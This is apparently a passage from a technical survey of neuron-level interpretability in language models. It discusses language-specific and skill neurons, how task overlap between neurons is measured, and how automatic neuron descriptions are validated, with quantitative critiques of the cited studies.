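### Do they help a skill transfer to another language?

Models can often use a skill learned in English in other languages, but they tend to do worse in languages with less training data. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adjusting language neurons would narrow this gap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on two tasks in English and tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the answer to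 a question in a passage.

Setting the neurons for the test language to their average, a high value, a low value or zero during the tests did not help consistently. With LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1, the best settings raised XNLI accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% for Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% for Urdu, but every setting reduced it for Vietnamese.

They also trained the attention layers along with only the language neurons in the feed-forward layers, which worked no better than using random neurons instead. This is a weaker test, because the attention layers may have learned the task so well that training the neurons could add little.

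Mondal and colleagues say that setting the neurons to zero makes the models worse at predicting text but does not cause a comparable loss on the tasks. Their XNLI results fit this, but their XQuAD results for LAPE neurons do not. In Llama 3.1, zeroing those neurons lowered the share of exactly correct XQuAD answers from 38% to 23% for Hindi and from 56% to 33% for Chinese.

The difference may be partly because XNLI requires only a choice among three labels, while XQuAD requires the exact words of the answer. Setting the Chinese neurons to their average reduced exact answers from 56% to 10%, but a score that gives credit for partly correct answers fell only from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers must still have contained some of the right text. The intervention may therefore have disrupted the model's wording of answers more than its ability to find them.

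### Choosing neurons by their contribution to the output

LAPE selects neurons by how often they fire, so it can select neurons that hardly affect the output. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) instead starts with the model's score for a prediction and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the parts that contributed. Each neuron's share is called its relevance.

They then look at how a neuron's relevance $R$ varies across texts in each language, using the kurtosis,

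$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R$. This is high when a few texts have extreme values. A neuron becomes a candidate for a language if its kurtosis is high for that language and low for the others. Interventions come only at the end, to check the chosen neurons. Kurtosis is a slightly odd choice, because a neuron that made a large and steady contribution to every Vietnamese text would have a low score.

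Le and Li set the chosen neurons in LLaMA-2 7B to zero and measured accuracy, in percent, on a multiple-choice test in each of three languages:

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English, by LAPE | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| English, by CRANE | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Vietnamese, by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
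| Chinese, by LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, by CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, as many as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

CRANE's neurons clearly matter more for these tests than LAPE's, but they are not very specific to a language. The tests have four options per question, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Disabling the Vietnamese neurons removed all of the model's advantage over guessing in Vietnamese and about half of it in English. Disabling the English neurons removed about half of the advantage in English and three quarters in Vietnamese. Disabling the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score less than disabling random neurons did.

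Le and Li summarise each set of neurons with an F1 score. Precision is the drop in accuracy on the target language divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop on any other language. Recall is the drop on the target language as a share of the original accuracy. The Vietnamese neurons have a precision of 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58, and a recall of 14.9 / 37.2, or 0.40, which gives an F1 of 0.47. This was the best result on these tests. However, neurons that damaged every language equally would have a precision of 0.5.

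Removing the same Vietnamese neurons had a more selective effect in the chat version of the model, reducing accuracy by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. This is better evidence that a model needs some neurons mainly for one language, although it is unclear why the chat version differs. Le and Li compare the effects of the CRANE and LAPE sets but don't report how many neurons the sets share.

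Despite these results, selecting neurons by activation can work. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, selected neurons by the average size of their activations in English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, then removed the top 2% for each in three instruction-tuned models. Compared with removing random neurons, this raised the loss on the matching text by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats, which multiplies perplexity by between 6 and 29. The loss on other text hardly changed. They measured how strongly neurons activated rather than how often, and tested text prediction rather than multiple-choice answers. Either difference could explain why their neurons mattered so much more than LAPE's did in CRANE's tests.

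### What multilingual alignment changes

Training can also change which neurons respond to which languages. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, studied "multilingual alignment", which trains a model to reason in other languages as it does in English. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem in, say, Chinese. A translation program scores how well each answer matches the model's English answer, and training favours the better matches.

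One study used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and ten languages, and separated neurons for exactly one language from those shared by two to nine. After alignment in Chinese and German, the model's average accuracy over the ten languages rose from 57.8% to 63.6%. Accuracy also improved in most languages outside the training, including French, where it rose from 56.8% to 69.2%.

The trained languages each lost an average of 37 single-language neurons and gained 232 shared ones. The other languages changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205. These changes are modest, since a non-English language had an average of 613 single-language neurons and 2,006 shared ones before training. About 96% of the single-language neurons stayed the same.

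Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new shared neurons help explain the improvement in untrained languages. The timing fits, but they didn't remove those neurons to see whether the gains disappeared. The training also changed other parts of the model, and those changes could have caused both the better answers and the new firing patterns.

### Knowledge of a language or its surface form?

Amplifying a neuron that already fires at the right strength needn't improve performance, even if the neuron holds something the model needs. The failure of amplification to help is therefore weaker evidence against the knowledge reading than it seems. Removing neurons is a better test of whether the model needs them, and the large losses that Armstrong and colleagues found show that some language neurons are essential for predicting text in their language. But predicting text takes spelling and vocabulary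 as well as grammar and facts, so a large loss doesn't show which of these the neurons supply.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics problems in English. Removing the Spanish neurons reduced accuracy by at most 4 points more than removing random neurons did, while removing the code neurons reduced it by 16 to 24 points more. So the Spanish neurons don't seem to hold mathematical ability that the models also use in English. They could still matter for mathematics in Spanish, which this test didn't include.

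They attribute the pattern to the tokens in the training data. Spanish, Chinese and code each have many characteristic tokens, so training can adjust some neurons for one without much affecting the others. School subjects share most of their English vocabulary, and none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed their test for specialising in a subject. This explanation fits the neurons' sensitivity to script and insensitivity to word order, but they did not test it by training models on different data.

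Most of the evidence fits the view that language neurons respond to the surface form of text, if surface form includes more than script. French and Spanish use nearly the same letters, yet LLaMA-2 70B has thousands of neurons for each, so these neurons must respond to something besides the letters, such as common words and word endings.

The knowledge that a model uses across languages may depend more on neurons that a search for language-specific neurons misses. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move a model's internal vectors between language-specific representations and a shared representation of meaning. It reports that these neurons are essential for reasoning and that many are not specific to any one language.

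## Do some neurons track a skill at a task?

The neurons described so far respond to something in the text, such as a word, a position or a language. A skill is something a model does with the text, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons whose activations predict the right answer on a task, and called them skill neurons. They studied RoBERTa-base, a small 12-layer model from 2019 that fills in blanks rather than writing text. Later researchers have extended the method to newer models.

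### Scoring a neuron with a soft prompt

The usual way to adapt a model to a task is to train its weights further, which would change the neurons. Prompt tuning avoids this by freezing all the weights and training only a soft prompt, a list of vectors that go into the input alongside the vectors for the text but don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts these vectors until the model gives the right answers. For film reviews, the input consisted of a blank, a soft prompt of 127 vectors and the review, and the model had to fill the blank with "Positive" or "Negative".

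The soft prompt also provides a fixed place to measure activations, which avoids having to average or take the maximum over a whole review. In RoBERTa, each soft prompt vector can collect information from the entire review through attention, so Wang and colleagues measured activations there. The method has six steps:

1. Train a soft prompt on the task.
2. For each neuron and each soft prompt vector, compute the average activation over the training examples. This is the threshold.
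3. On a separate set of examples, treat an activation above the threshold as a prediction of label 1 and anything else as a prediction of label 0. Compute the accuracy of these predictions.
4. If the accuracy is below 50%, subtract it from 100%.
5. Keep the result for the best soft prompt vector.
6. Repeat with five separately trained soft prompts and average the results.

In symbols, steps 3 to 6 are

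$$\mathrm{Acc}(j,p)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[a_j(p,x)>\bar a_j(p)\big]=y\Big],$$

$$\mathrm{Pred}(j)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\;\max_{p\in P_i}\;\max\{\mathrm{Acc}(j,p),\;1-\mathrm{Acc}(j,p)\}.$$

Here $a_j(p,x)$ is neuron $j$'s activation on soft prompt vector $p$ when the input is $x$, $\bar a_j(p)$ is the threshold, $y$ is the label and $D$ is the set of test examples. $P_i$ is the $i$-th soft prompt, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The final score is the neuron's predictivity.

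Step 4 is needed because a neuron that consistently predicts the opposite label is as informative as one that predicts the correct label. Suppose a neuron is above its threshold on 10% of favourable reviews and 90% of unfavourable ones. Its accuracy is 10%, but reversing its predictions would raise that to 90%. A later layer can reverse them by giving the neuron a negative weight. Wang and colleagues compare such neurons to inhibitory neurons in the brain, which also contribute to its functions.

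Because the method keeps the best of many results, even a neuron with no information about the label scores above 0.5. If the 127 vectors gave independent results, such a neuron would score about 0.52 on 5,000 examples and about 0.64 on 100. Wang and colleagues used thousands of examples per task, so this hardly affects their results, but it matters for smaller test sets.

### Single neurons that nearly match the whole model

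They tested seven tasks. In SST-2 and IMDB, the model decides whether a film review is favourable, and in Tweet it does the same for tweets, with "neutral" as a third label. In MNLI, it decides how two sentences are related, using the same three labels as XNLI. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In AG News and DBpedia, it classifies texts by topic, with each dataset reduced to two topics. These are business and sports for AG News, and companies and athletes for DBpedia.

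The table shows accuracy in percent. The four middle columns are for the best neuron in an untrained model, then in the trained model with a random soft prompt, a prompt in ordinary words and a tuned soft prompt. For the two tasks with three labels, a small classifier combined two neurons. The last column is for the whole model with a tuned soft prompt.

| Task | Guessing | Untrained model | Random prompt | Worded prompt | Tuned prompt | Whole model |
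|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| Tweet | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

With a tuned prompt, a single neuron scores within half a point of the whole model on five of the seven tasks. Where the neuron is slightly ahead, the lead is no larger than the variation between training runs. The 92.0% on IMDB is close to the 92.3% that Radford and colleagues got from their sentiment unit. Tweet is the clear exception, where the two neurons score 14 points below the model.

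The neurons also seem to matter for the model's answers. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to the most predictive neurons, accuracy fell much more than when they added it to random neurons. On tweets, noise in the neurons for film reviews also reduced accuracy more than noise in the neurons for unrelated tasks. The rankings of neurons were more similar for tasks of the same type, and differed most between types in the higher layers.

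They also kept only the top 2% of neurons active in the top nine layers and fixed the rest at their average activations. After they trained new soft prompts, accuracy was 2.5 points lower on SST-2 and 6.8 points lower on MNLI. They don't report results for a random 2%, and a new soft prompt might adapt fairly well to other sets of neurons too, so it's hard to say how much the choice of neurons mattered.

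### Do the neurons come from pre-training?

Tuning a soft prompt can't create neurons, because the weights are frozen. But it changes part of the neurons' input, so it could make a neuron predictive that otherwise wouldn't be. The random and worded prompts in the table test this, since neither is trained on the task.

For topics, the best neuron is almost perfect even with a random prompt, which is good evidence that pre-training produced it. The film review neurons are also well above the untrained model. The evidence is much weaker for MNLI, where the best neurons are only about 7 points above guessing before tuning, which adds another 34. There is no evidence for Tweet. The untrained model got the same 48.3% in all five trials, which suggests that the classifier gave every tweet the most common label, and the trained model did no better without a tuned prompt.

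Wang and colleagues have another argument that the neurons' skill comes from pre-training. They also adapted the model by adding small new layers or by training only the offsets, both of which keep the neurons' weights fixed. Adding noise to the neurons they had found with soft prompts made these models less accurate too, so the neurons are not just a product of one way of adapting the model.

### Skill, label or cue?

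A neuron can predict the right answer without doing anything we would call a skill. It might track the model's own answer after other neurons have worked it out, or a cue in the text that usually goes with the label. Here are four invented film reviews, with the word "bad" as the cue:

| Review | Label | Contains "bad" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | Favourable | No | Favourable |
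| "Bad acting and a bad script" | Unfavourable | Yes | Unfavourable |
| "Not bad at all" | Favourable | Yes | Favourable |
| "I want my two hours back" | Unfavourable | No | Favourable |

On the first two reviews, a neuron gives the same result whether it tracks the label, the word "bad" or the model's answer. The third review separates the word "bad" from the label and the model's answer, and the fourth separates the label from the model's answer. If nearly all of the test examples are like the first two, predictivity can't distinguish these explanations. On IMDB, the model's answer matches the label 91.6% of the time, so a neuron that only tracked the model's answer would have a predictivity of about 0.916, almost the same as that of the best neuron found.

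Wang and colleagues tried to rule out two simpler explanations, one being that the neurons depend on the particular words the model has to produce. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random words and retrained, the rankings of neurons stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence that the neurons don't depend on specific output words, but they could still track the answer in a more general form.

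The other explanation was that the neurons respond to individual words in the text. For each task's top neuron, Wang and colleagues listed the words that activated it most and least, and the words whose vectors were most and least similar to its weights. They concluded that the words for SST-2 don't convey sentiment. This is doubtful, because the ten words least similar to the neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", all plausible criticisms of a film. But the list isn't strong evidence that the neuron responds to individual sentiment words, because a neuron above the first layer receives much more than the original word vectors.

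Adversarial examples are a better test. These are texts altered slightly to make models fail, for example with typos or a distracting sentence, without changing the right answer. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (Ackermann and Ohmer, 2023) repeated the search in RoBERTa and extended it to T5's encoder, the part that reads the input. Both models had highly predictive neurons, and zeroing these reduced accuracy much more than zeroing random ones.

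On three adversarial datasets, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87–99% to 37–45%, which is worse than guessing. Its ranking of neurons also changed completely, with a correlation of only −0.01 to 0.07 between a neuron's predictivity on ordinary examples and on adversarial ones. In T5, the correlation was 0.57 to 0.84, and setting the neurons found with ordinary data to zero also hurt T5's performance on the two adversarial datasets where it was still better than guessing.

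So RoBERTa's neurons were not tracking the right answer, or they would have kept doing so on the altered texts. They could have been tracking cues that the alterations disrupted, or the model's own answers, which were now wrong more often than right. T5's neurons carried over better, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the adversarial examples were designed to fool BERT and RoBERTa. T5 also has many neurons that are almost never active. These rank low on any dataset, which raises the correlation, although Ackermann and Ohmer still found a clear difference after adjusting for this.

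They also found that almost every neuron predicted the adversarial labels better than the model did. This is partly because predictivity can't fall below 0.5, so any neuron scores higher than a model that does worse than guessing. Choosing the best of many prompt vectors raises the neurons' scores further. However, the most predictive neurons still beat the model when the researchers didn't reverse any predictions, so these neurons may contain information that the model doesn't use.

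### Extending the method to models that generate text

Predictivity needs a task with a few fixed labels. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (November 2025) replace the label with any number they can compute for each example. This could be 1 or 0 for the kind of skill an example calls for, or the model's own loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. They correlate this number with each neuron's activation on the soft prompt and pick the neurons with the strongest correlations. They then read the examples with the highest and lowest activations to see what they have in common. If the number is a yes/no label, the method again finds neurons that predict the label.

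The soft prompt also can't stay at the beginning of the input when the model generates text. Such a model reads from left to right, so vectors placed there would have no information about the question. Zhao and colleagues put 20 trained vectors between the question and the answer. They used an instruction-tuned Qwen 1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters, which is a gated model, and measured each neuron by the product of its gate and its linear input.

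In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote pairs of questions and answers that called for either spatial reasoning or a metaphor. The most strongly correlated neuron had clearly different activations for the two. It may not help with spatial reasoning, though, because questions about where objects are also use different words from requests for metaphors. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, a ball is to the right of a box, the box is on a table, and the answer places the ball to the right of the table. That doesn't follow, since the ball could be on the table too, so a neuron that separates this example from the metaphors is detecting a spatial question rather than correct spatial reasoning.

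The second experiment used HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that use shortcuts to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to say yes whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. A model using it would conclude that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor". Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations distinguish examples about this shortcut from the rest of the dataset. The top ten had correlations of at least 0.43 with this label, while most neurons had low correlations. At a correlation of 0.43, the label accounts for only about 18% of the variance in a neuron's activation. Finding such a neuron also doesn't show that the model uses the shortcut.

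The third experiment needed no label for a skill. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations correlated with its loss. For one neuron, the ten questions with the lowest activations were all multiplications that one could answer from the last digit alone. For example, 56,510 × 52,373 has to end in 0 because 0 × 3 = 0, so if only one option ends in 0, there's no need to multiply the full numbers. Across the dataset, the neuron's activations differed clearly between questions with and without this shortcut.

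The method thus found a pattern that nobody had specified in advance. The neuron might detect that the last digit settles the answer, but it might also respond to multiplication in general or track the model's confidence, which would fit its correlation with loss. A direct test would keep the question the same and change the wrong options so that they also end in 0. The change should affect a neuron that tracks the shortcut, but not one that detects multiplication. If accuracy also fell, this would suggest that the model had been using the last digit.

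Zhao and colleagues say that their method shows only correlation, and they leave causal tests to future work. Correlational and causal tests can give very different results. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons within attention heads by how much their activations reveal about the information in question, and separately by the effect of ablating them. The two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models.

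### Do different tasks activate different neurons?

If neurons track skills, different tasks should rely on at least partly different neurons. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) compared question answering, summarisation and translation in Llama-3.2-3B. They wanted a small device to be able to load only the neurons that a task needs. They ranked the neurons in each layer by activation size and kept the top 40%.

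For each task, they made ten such lists, each from ten prompts. Lists for the same task overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5%, while lists for different tasks overlapped by only 24% to 26%. They take this as evidence that each task activates its own set of neurons.

But lists this long overlap a lot by chance, and how much depends on the definition of overlap, which Kabakibo and colleagues don't give. Two random lists that each contain 40% of the neurons have 16% of all neurons in common. That is 40% of each list. If overlap instead means Jaccard similarity, it is

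$$\frac{0.16}{0.40+0.40-0.16}=0.25,$$

or 25%. By this definition, the lists for different tasks are no more alike than random ones. By the other, they are less alike than random lists, so the tasks would be using different neurons to a surprising degree. The overlap within a task is well above chance either way.

The results also conflict with each other. An earlier comparison in the same paper, again with the top 40% of neurons, gives a higher overlap of 68% to 72% between different tasks. Kabakibo and colleagues use this figure to argue that a core of neurons is active on every task, but they don't explain why the two comparisons differ. If the higher figure is right, lists from different tasks are about as similar as lists from the same task. However, the lists in the earlier comparison were made from 100 prompts instead of ten, which makes them less noisy.

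They did show that the choice of neurons matters. When they loaded 70% of the neurons using their rankings and ran an existing speed-up method on top, Llama-3.2-3B answered 11.6% of questions in one test exactly right, compared with 0.3% when they loaded a random 70%. But the chosen neurons included the general core, so this doesn't show that they are specific to a task. Loading neurons chosen for translation and then testing question answering would have been more informative.

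### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

Other researchers choose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, much as Le and Li did for language neurons. Leng and Xiong, in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, do this with gradients and then test the neurons by switching them off. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, use the score

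$$A_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial a_j},$$

where $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer $y$. The derivative measures how quickly this probability changes with the neuron's activation, so the product estimates how much it would drop if the activation were zero. For example, an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.01 give an estimated drop of 0.02. The estimate assumes that the effect is a straight line all the way down to zero.

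Onami and colleagues applied this to seven models and seven benchmarks: three on law, and one each on mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They also counted elements of the attention layers as neurons. When they set the top 0.5% of neurons for a benchmark to zero, accuracy on that benchmark usually fell almost to zero. Zeroing the same number of random neurons usually lowered accuracy far less.

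Removing the neurons cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PIQA, a common-sense benchmark, from 78.8% to 0.0%. PIQA questions have two options, so a model that had lost all its common sense but still picked one would be right about half the time. Qwen3-8B must have stopped giving usable answers, so the removed neurons were probably needed to answer in the right form, whatever else they did. Some of the original scores also seem to depend on the form of the answers. Removing random neurons raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Chinese law from 25.0% to 46.4%, and this is unlikely to have added legal knowledge.

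In several models, removing the neurons for one benchmark also ruined performance on the others. Onami and colleagues therefore left out neurons that were in the top 0.5% for all seven benchmarks. These made up 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons selected in Llama-3.1-8B, but GPT-OSS-20B had none. Removing the remaining neurons for a benchmark then reduced accuracy only on that benchmark. This shows that these neurons are specific to something about the benchmark, but it could be the form of the questions as much as their subject.

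Other results suggest that a task's format matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the parts of a model that matter most for different tasks. The sets of neurons barely overlapped, with a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.19, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark, at 0.35 to 0.56. For larger components, however, one method found similarities of 0.46 to 0.86 between the science questions and a task about copying colours. These tasks are all multiple-choice. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) shuffles the answer options so that a neuron that merely favours the first option isn't mistaken for a neuron for the task.

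### Pairs of questions with the same form

A stronger way to control for form is to compare two versions of a question that differ in one detail. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. A pair might be "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", or two stories, one in which someone takes credit for another person's work and one in which they help with a flat tyre. A neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the two versions, multiplied by a derivative that measures how much its activation affects the choice between the two answers. A neuron that responds only to the form has the same activation on both versions, so its score is zero.

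They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 12.9% within a group and 3.0% across groups. Two random sets of that size would average about 0.05%, so even tasks in different groups share far more neurons than expected by chance.

Han and colleagues tested the neurons directly by replacing their activations with those from the other version of the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on other tasks.

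| Neurons from a task in | Loss within the group | Loss in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average loss was 25.9 points within a group and 2.5 across groups. The within-group average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so about two thirds of the within-group pairs. Giving each group equal weight lowers the within-group average to about 19 points. The nine arithmetic tasks are also quite similar, and some differ mainly in whether numbers appear as digits or words. But the pattern holds in all four groups and all six models.

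The neurons also affect tasks that the researchers didn't use to choose them, which a cue specific to one dataset wouldn't explain. This is the best evidence here that some neurons serve a broad kind of task rather than one benchmark.

Shared vocabulary is another possible explanation, since social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. When Han and colleagues checked this, they found that the overlap between neurons contained information beyond the similarity of the prompts. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from the other tasks but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

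Neither check fully rules out that some of the reasoning neurons track the kind of answer instead of the skill. Arithmetic tasks all end in a number, and the emotion tasks end in a word for a feeling. Most of the reasoning neurons are in the middle and later layers, where some of them could be raising the probability of number words or emotion words in general. GPT-2 might lack this pattern only because it rarely reaches the right answer. One could separate skill from answer type by asking arithmetic questions with "yes" or "no" as the answer and checking whether the same neurons still matter.

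## How can one check that a neuron's label is right and that the model uses the neuron?

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the passages that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how badly this can go wrong. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and recorded the 768 values in its final layer at the special token that begins each sentence. They call these values neurons, although they are not feed-forward neurons. Number 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each source, but never the same one:

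| Source | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | A character takes out an object, such as a business card |

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and 14% of the random sets. But the patterns depended on the source of the sentences, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

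Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons for this. Each source covers only a narrow range of sentences, so the top examples from two sources can come from quite different regions of BERT's vector space. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so if one sentence has an extreme value, similar ones probably do too, and they may share a topic that has nothing to do with what the value represents. Some annotators also find patterns more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

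Random directions produced patterns as often as single neurons did (82%). We would expect this in the residual stream, where no coordinate has a special status, so the illusion may be weaker for feed-forward neurons. It still occurs there, as with the Pythia neuron for "prime factors", whose top examples are mostly fragments of German words.

Some of BERT's activations did track something consistent. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest. For 1.9% of neuron-token pairs, this happened in all four sources of text. By chance, it would happen for 1.7% of pairs in a single source and almost never in all four. So a label needs checking on several kinds of text, and on moderate activations as well as the strongest.

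### Automatic labels and their scores

Nobody can read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had GPT-4 do it for GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short description.
2. Given only the description, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages, on a scale from 0 to 10.
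3. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

OpenAI's summary of the same name reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. Some of the low scores may be due to the neurons rather than GPT-4, because a polysemantic neuron has no short, accurate description.

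Even a label with a high score can be wrong, because the score comes from only ten passages, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%.

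We can calculate the effect on the correlation by treating each passage as a single token. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of tokens, and its description covers those tokens and an equal number on which the neuron doesn't fire. On ordinary text, the correlation between the description and the firing is 0.70. If tokens on which the neuron fires make up half the sample, the correlation rises to 0.99, so the description looks almost perfect.

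Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in real neurons. When they doubled the number of positive labels at random, the correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons on an ordinary sample, but for only 60% on a sample that was half top examples. They also tested scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Correlation on ordinary samples distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones better than any other score, while correlation on the mixed samples was among the worst.

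Huang and colleagues then tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, then tested whether the neuron fired on them. Over 95% of the test sentences were valid when checked by hand. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description.

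The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions (recall), and only 50% of their firings were on such words (precision). For example, the neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues, like Oikarinen and colleagues, use the terms "recall" and "precision" the other way round from how they are used here.

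The test is a little stricter than the claim it checks. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas Bills and colleagues meant a score of 0.8 to show that a description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. A description could be right about those and wrong about many weak ones. But if a neuron doesn't fire on "Thursday", that is a problem for the label "days of the week" whatever the threshold.

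### Better descriptions, similar tests

Choi and colleagues improved the procedure and applied it to all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 5 cents per neuron. Because this is a gated model, they described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For example, one neuron has strong positive activations on words such as "Eastern" and strong negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest.

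The biggest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. For each neuron and sign, a language model wrote 25 descriptions, and a second model, trained to predict activations from descriptions, scored them. Descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

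On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert who could revise each one to raise its score. The scores were this high partly because the scoring model had special training. When a model without that training made the predictions, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. Choi and colleagues warn that the trained scorer may have learned links between descriptions and activations that a human reader wouldn't see.

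The researchers scored the descriptions on 20 top passages and only five random ones, an even more lopsided sample than Bills and colleagues used. The high scores therefore don't show that the descriptions aren't too broad. The researchers themselves found "bible" neurons that fired on text unrelated to the Bible.

Later methods keep much of this design. *NeuronScope* (2026), which aims to describe polysemantic neurons, also scores a description by how well the activations predicted from it correlate with the real ones on held-out text. Huang and colleagues generated new text to fit a description. Used alone, this method has the opposite bias and favours labels that are too narrow because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, the generated text never covers everything that fits the label. Huang and colleagues avoided this by also collecting text on which the neuron fired.

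All these scores concern only the neuron's inputs. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) considers tests of the neuron's effect on the output more rigorous. In one such test, the researcher activates the neuron artificially and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts, for example, whether a particular word becomes more likely.

### Predicting, needing and controlling

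People who say that a model has a neuron for something may mean any of these claims:

- **The neuron predicts the property.** Its activation differs between text with the property and text without it.
- **The model needs the neuron.** Removing it makes the model worse at something that depends on the property.
- **The neuron controls a behaviour.** Changing its activation changes the output in the expected way.

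A neuron can carry information, be needed by the model, or control something specific in the output, and none of these guarantees the others. Later layers may not use the information a neuron carries, or other neurons may do the same job, so the model works without it. Removing a neuron can also disrupt the text even if that neuron controls nothing specific.

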